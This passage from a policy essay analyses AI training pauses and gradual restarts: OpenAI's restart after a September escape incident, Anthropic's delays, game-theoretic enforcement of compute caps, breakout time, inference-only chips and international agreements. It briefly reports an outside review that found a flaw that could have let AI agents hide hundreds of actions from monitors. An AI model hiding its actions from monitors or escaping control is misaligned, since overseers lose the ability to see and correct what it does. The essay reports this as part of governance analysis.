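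The outside review was published after training had restarted and did not assess the restart. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, published a pilot review from earlier in the year. It had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

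In November OpenAI made staged approval a general rule. A model now needs a safety review to move from research to staff use and another before public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a board committee of OpenAI's controlling foundation oversees them. NIH also built a system of staged approval, but at OpenAI the people seeking approval work for the organisation that runs the system.

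### Anthropic's pauses

In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that it had halted cybersecurity tests run with outside parties and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. It then resumed part of that training. Its other development continued, and Anthropic itself decided what was safe to resume.

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is a different kind of pause because no incident prompted it, WPXI reports. It postpones pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. Anthropic wants to use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. The company is still selling its existing products. It has published no test for whether its progress by January is good enough to begin pretraining.

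Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't verify the delay, since Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. The blog still thinks there was some delay, because Anthropic's October stock-market prospectus mentioned one of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The prospectus is some evidence of the delay but not of the quality of the safety work, which investors have little reason to ask about.

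### What carries over to a compute cap

These AI pauses were too short to test the overhang argument. If feasible training runs grow by 0.5 OOM a year, developers could do a run only about 4% larger after an 11-day pause and 14% larger after six weeks. A company could scale up by that much without any visible jump. The recombinant DNA halt was longer, but biologists weren't accumulating chips during it, so it doesn't test the argument either.

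OpenAI's August restart came closest to a gradual increase in compute. The company ran smaller training jobs first and used them to decide whether the largest could go ahead. A stepped cap would work the same way, though OpenAI's steps took only days. In other cases, companies and governments staged their restarts by containment, access or project rather than by the size of the work. Regulators could combine a compute cap with conditions of this kind. For instance, they might allow a larger run only in a data centre without internet access, then relax that condition once the model had passed its tests, without changing the cap.

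NIH's method of enforcement carries over less well to AI. It could take away a grant, and each university had a committee that knew what its laboratories were doing. The AI companies of 2026 answered to no outside authority when they restarted. A legal cap would need both a penalty and a local inspector. The inspector may be harder to arrange, because few people outside the companies understand the work.

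NIH kept loosening its DNA rules for years and never had to restore most of the old restrictions. By contrast, OpenAI had to stop again 23 days after it restarted its largest run, and Arab News reports that the company expects to pause again as AI develops. That experience supports the automatic circuit-breakers that Calero wants for a rising limit. OpenAI halted its other runs within days of the September escape because it could decide alone. Two governments that had to agree first might take much longer.

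## Would a gradual restart survive pressure from competitors?

A rising compute limit lasts only while the companies and countries under it would rather wait for the next increase than exceed the limit early. At every step, each of them could gain a lead by moving first. A party with more spare chips can gain a larger lead, because it can get further before anyone reacts.

### When does waiting pay?

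Suppose a country is considering a secret training run above the limit. Let L be the value of the lead it would gain if nobody stopped it in time, and q the chance that somebody does. A country that fails pays a penalty P and loses V, the value of all the later steps the agreement would have allowed it. Waiting is worth V. Cheating is worth V + L if it succeeds and −P if it fails, so waiting pays when

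q × (V + P) > (1 − q) × L

In other words, the chance of detection has to exceed L / (L + V + P).

As a rough illustration, suppose each OOM of backlog is worth 15, the penalty is 20 and each year's permitted step is worth 10. The later steps are then worth 10 in total if the parties expect the agreement to have a 50% chance of surviving each year, and 90 if they expect a 90% chance. The table shows the lowest chance of detection at which waiting is the better choice.

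| Backlog | Total halt with no next step | Ramp with a 50% chance of surviving each year | Ramp with a 90% chance of surviving each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 43% | 33% | 12% |
| 2 OOM | 60% | 50% | 21% |
| 3 OOM | 69% | 60% | 29% |

The values are invented, but the pattern holds for other values. A larger backlog requires better inspection, so a ramp too slow to shrink the backlog gets harder to enforce every year. A country that thinks the agreement will soon collapse has little to lose by cheating, which makes collapse more likely.

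Inspectors also have to detect violations in time. If a country has already finished its model, it may have the lead, and a fine would mean little to it. A government can make penalties severe enough to deter any company within its borders, but only the other parties to an agreement can penalize a country.

### Would each side wait if the other did?

The example leaves out the reason for the limit, which is that a country that rushes ahead may lose control of what it builds. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, considers this risk in a 2026 essay on restraining AI development. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. He thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does.

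In Carlsmith's example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If a surviving world scores 100 when your country leads it, 40 when the rival does and 70 when they share it, the expected scores are 50, 16 and 63. Your country then does better by rushing if the rival rushes (50 against 16) and by waiting if the rival waits (63 against 50). Both sides rushing and both sides waiting are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. Carlsmith therefore warns that assuming the other side will defect can be self-fulfilling.

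This works only if leaders believe rushing is dangerous. If a leader thinks rushing carries a 5% risk, rushing against a rival that waits is worth 95 to that leader, while waiting is worth at most 70. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, which only inspections and penalties can solve. Carlsmith also allows for leaders who doubt the danger so much that they wouldn't want a slowdown even if everyone joined.

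### Is a total halt easier to hold than a ramp?

In the table, a ramp can survive weaker inspection than a halt, because a party that cheats risks losing future steps. A ramp also keeps lawful developers ahead of hidden ones for longer. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, if the leaders stopped, a secret project with a tenth of their compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. If the compute used in the leaders' runs grew by 0.2 OOM a year instead, those projects would need about four and eight years. The calculation assumes that the secret projects get no more chips and that only they benefit from better methods.

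Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last for decades, because many parties could develop AI unsafely, new political leaders may withdraw from it, and nobody can reliably verify limits on research. He would prefer restraints that continue to apply at each new level of capability, with a realistic way to earn the next one. He also thinks governments are less likely to adopt a plan without a way to advance.

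The main argument for a halt over a cap is that inspectors can check a halt more easily. If nobody may train a large model, any large training run on a declared chip is a violation, whereas a cap requires inspectors to work out how large each run is and whether a company has split one run into several.

A gradual restart also leaves open a loophole that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes. A country could do forbidden research on a small secret cluster, then use the results in a large training run on its monitored chips. Under a halt, all training on monitored chips is banned, so the country could use its discoveries only on chips it had hidden.

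Approving a next step is also harder than forbidding one. Within one country, a regulator can read a company's safety case and keep its secrets from competitors. Carlsmith sees no obvious body that could do this for both the United States and China. Assessors would need to know how an American company trained its model. If some assessors worked for the Chinese government, the US government would expect the methods to leak, perhaps into a secret Chinese project. The two countries could publish all their research, as Plan A proposes, but the leading country would give up its advantage in methods.

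If the compute cap rises on a fixed schedule, rivals don't have to review each other's safety cases, but the cap rises whether or not the next step is safe. Raising the cap only when safety conditions are met is safer, but harder for rivals to do together because it requires that review.

AI Futures Project considers a complete halt the simplest option and recommends it as a stopgap until regulators can enforce something better. It thinks the United States could impose one on its own companies with almost no preparation. If rival countries halted together without preparing, each might have to switch off most of its GPUs for a time.

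Given the table, it makes sense to start with a halt and move to a ramp later. At a backlog of 2 OOM, a halt needs a 60% chance of detection, and a ramp that few people expect to last needs 50%. The ramp is more stable only if measuring the size of runs, instead of just forbidding them, lowers the chance of detection by less than ten percentage points. The drop would probably be larger at first, while inspectors were new to the job. Later, with working equipment and a record of compliance, the ramp should be more stable.

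### How much lead is there to spend?

A company or country can also slow down alone until its competitors catch up, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the gap between the leading American companies seldom exceeds a few months, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American methods and from distilling American models.

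Slowing down instead of stopping doesn't increase the total delay that a lead allows. Suppose the lead is six months and China would take 12 months to catch up if the United States halted, because China moves at half its usual speed when it has nothing new to copy. If American companies ran at half speed instead, China might run at three-quarters speed and catch up after 24 months. By then the American companies would have made 12 months' worth of progress, so the delay would again be 12 months. Any other steady speed gives the same delay, as long as China's speed falls in proportion to the American slowdown. A gradual restart only lets the leader choose when to use the delay, for example by saving most of it for the critical window.

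A company that delays alone can't do so for long without falling behind, because its rivals keep going. If it has a three-month lead over a rival that doesn't depend on copying it, it can delay for three months before the rival catches up. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

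A delay can also postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than its own length. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland, a member of the AI Futures Project, reports that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days in the group's model, because other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's 14-day wait would have a larger effect if it stayed in place throughout the automation of AI research, delaying full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, the median delays are about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

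A gradual restart by one company can't last through several steps unless rivals join, so it is useful mainly as practice and as an example to others.

One country acting alone has about a year before foreign rivals catch up. A national law binds all its companies at once, so none of them loses ground to a domestic rival. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such laws, since governments already require safety approval for aircraft and nuclear plants. AI Futures Project says the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments' hackers, so if they raced ahead, China might soon steal the same capabilities. Slowing down while improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead at the most dangerous levels of capability.

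In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose extending the American lead to gain more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. These aims partly conflict, because export controls may give the United States time to raise its compute limits gradually, but they also give Beijing reason to suspect that a joint limit would keep China permanently behind.

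AI Futures Project estimates that an agreement could provide years, and potentially decades, of extra time. The four-year pause and four-year ramp in the earlier example would last eight years, far longer than the United States could manage alone. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. Carlsmith expects that a large coalition controlling compute could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he is much less sure about decades.

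### Setting the limit by breakout time

Each country in an agreement needs enough warning to respond if another one breaks it. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to keep Iran's breakout time, which is how long it would need to produce enough material for one bomb, at a year or more. For AI, breakout time is how long a party that abandoned the agreement would need to build a system with the forbidden abilities. The agreement could let the compute cap rise only if breakout time stayed above, say, two years.

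In a simple model, let D be the distance in OOM between the largest run a country could do and the effective compute at which AI becomes dangerous. Let e be the growth of that country's effective compute in OOM a year. Then

breakout time = time to prepare a run + D / e

If preparation takes six months, D is 1.5 and e is 1.0, the breakout time is two years. If the pause then continues for 18 months while chips and methods keep improving at the same pace, D falls to zero and the breakout time falls to six months, even though nobody has raised the cap.

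The formula for breakout time includes how many chips a country has and how good its methods are, which determine what it could do after leaving the pause, but not the cap. A planner who wants a longer breakout time therefore has to limit chips, methods or both. Lowering the cap helps only if developers need experience with intermediate models before they can train much larger ones, which Stein-Perlman thinks they do.

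Nobody knows where the danger level is, so any estimate of breakout time would be very uncertain. AI that speeds up research raises e, and a leaked method shortens the breakout time for everyone. To lengthen it again, governments might have to take chips out of service or withdraw models that people already use. They would also have to notice a violation and agree on a response within the breakout time. Even a long breakout time doesn't stop a country from openly leaving the agreement, as the United States left the Iran deal in 2018.

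### Chips that cannot train new models

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause" of about ten years, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. The new chips would restrict some of the operations that training needs, and could be set up to run only approved models.

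Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, who co-wrote the paper, summarise its plan in the newspaper article *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. Governments would phase out the old training chips once production of the new ones had grown. Some inference-only chips would have an approved model's design and weights built into the circuits. Companies already make chips for a single model, but few customers want them because a better model soon comes along. A pause on new models would make such chips more attractive.

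The argument that the plan is enforceable is that only a few companies can make advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to deliver. ASML relies on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and that nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today. It concludes that halting production worldwide is feasible.

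Under an ordinary cap, companies could start training on their backlog of chips immediately. A hardwired pause would remove most of that backlog, so developers would have to wait for factories to make more. In the formula, retiring 90% of a country's training chips adds 1 OOM to D, which lengthens the breakout time by a year if e is 1.0. Governments could then control the ramp with an annual production quota for training chips. Inspectors can count chips leaving a few factories more easily than they can measure training runs in many data centres.

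The plan is weaker on chips that companies and governments already own. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking those already sold. As with the proposals to destroy existing chips, hidden chips would matter more once most others were gone. The article's English version in Mint accepts that a pause might fail without a thorough count of existing chips. But the article argues that training a model well beyond GPT-6 Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that anyone cheating would have to pretend that all of them were serving customers. This protection would weaken as methods improved, so the article says that how long the pause could last depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. *The Closing Window* also raises the more speculative possibility of a new way to make AI chips without today's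 huge factories.

The plan acknowledges other problems. Leaders in Washington and Beijing may be too impatient to keep cooperating, and the companies that own the approved models could become protected monopolies unless governments regulate them. Those companies and their chip suppliers would also have a reason to oppose the restart, since a new model could make their hardware obsolete. Their opposition would make the pause more stable but could also prevent a safe restart.

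One proposal would allow some training during the pause in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training chips for declared work that others could inspect. Gradually enlarging these preserves might be a practical way to begin the restart, because inspectors would already be there.

### Threats against the other side's computers

Plan A includes a threat, called mutually assured compute destruction, to destroy the chips built since the deal if the deal breaks down. 80,000 Hours describes two ways to make this threat credible. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or each could build its new data centres in a third country within the other's reach. Under the second option, the United States would build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that either could destroy the other's machines without killing anyone or attacking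 the other's territory.

In the payoff example, if the threat meant that a country caught cheating also lost chips worth 40 to it, the penalty would rise from 20 to 60. With a backlog of 2 OOM and an even chance that the agreement survives each year, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 50% to 30%. The threat would also reduce the gain from leaving openly, since neither country could race on the chips it had gathered during the deal.

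But the same chips would also serve customers, and by the mid-2030s much of the economy might depend on them. Leaders would be reluctant to let a rival switch them off, and might doubt that the rival would do so over a minor violation. A country that disabled the switch, or used its own first, could race with its chips intact while the other's were destroyed. The scheme also does not cover hidden chips or those built before the deal. AI Futures Project considers the scheme less important when one country slows down alone, since little extra compute would build up in a year.

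In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expressed hope that countries would restrain one another without any agreement, by sabotaging, or threatening to sabotage, frontier AI projects they considered dangerous. Carlsmith, who summarises the proposal, sees it as a serious advantage that such a balance could emerge by itself from existing rivalries. At a glance, though, it looks dangerously unstable to him, because it would fail if countries learned to defend their projects. Attacks on data centres could also start a war between great powers.

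Sabotage and a gradually rising compute limit might support each other. Each country would know from the published limit which projects its rival had agreed to tolerate, and the threat of sabotage would help enforce the limit when diplomacy failed. But a country could also sabotage a permitted training run because it suspected cheating or feared falling behind. Inspections would make that less likely by letting each side prove that its runs were within the limit.

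### Objections to restraint between countries

Many sceptics doubt that countries will ever agree to any of this. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that geopolitics is already undermining even the narrower proposal for a slowdown at the frontier, with agreed thresholds and verification among the few countries able to build the strongest systems. It says that serious advocates do not want to freeze all AI for ever.

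The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, which would leave nothing definite to limit, though he still preferred "pacing" to a pause. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* takes the opposite view and proposes rules that don't depend on measuring capability. Inspectors could start with the jobs using the most compute and check whether they were capability research. They could also limit how long AI agents work unsupervised and stop the agents from starting training runs or approving new deployments. These rules address part of Lambert's objection, but they would require access to each country's most closely guarded laboratories.

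One of Carlsmith's biggest uncertainties is about progress in AI methods, because a government can't easily tell whether a rival is secretly improving them on a few hidden chips. Surveillance thorough enough to be sure would itself be frightening. He also worries that an international body strong enough to control AI could concentrate power dangerously, and that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states. He doesn't think these objections settle the matter, because unrestrained AI development could also concentrate power, and an agreement could divide oversight among independent bodies and expire unless governments renewed it.

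He also asks how much delay is worthwhile. He roughly estimates the average person's yearly chance of dying at 0.75% and the yearly risk of a non-AI catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples civilisation at 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would remove both, another year of delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks this is easy to achieve for several years, but probably not for decades. The standard for each step therefore shouldn't be near certainty. He would also let the standard change if unapproved projects were catching up, so competition would affect the ramp rate even under an agreement.

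### Where the governments stand

Neither the US nor China has accepted a limit on frontier training. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump dismissed the risks, defended light regulation and said the United States had to stay ahead of China, according to the L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Nautilus reported that autumn that both governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. They have started talking, though, and the White House has set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomes. He also says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence supports steps like his plan for evaluators inside companies. A hotline could help the two governments clear up a suspected violation, but it provides no way to count chips or inspect training runs.

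There is less evidence about what Beijing would accept. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after it reportedly filed to go public at a valuation near $1 trillion. This is academic comment, not government policy, but it suggests that some Chinese observers may see such calls as commercially motivated. Some Americans do too. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted in the L.A. Times, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI want to shape regulation to keep out competitors.

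Pressure for limits has grown within the industry. Over the summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The federal law that Amodei proposed on 30 November would require risk assessments and testing in addition to the waiting period. Lotz reports that calls for restrictions are growing in Washington, where the balance of power is about to change.

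Amodei and Lifland disagree over what to do first. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In his reply, Lifland argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would restart American development as slowly as possible without losing the lead, while trying to slow China down. The speed of the American restart would then depend on how fast Chinese companies were catching up, whether or not safety research had kept pace.
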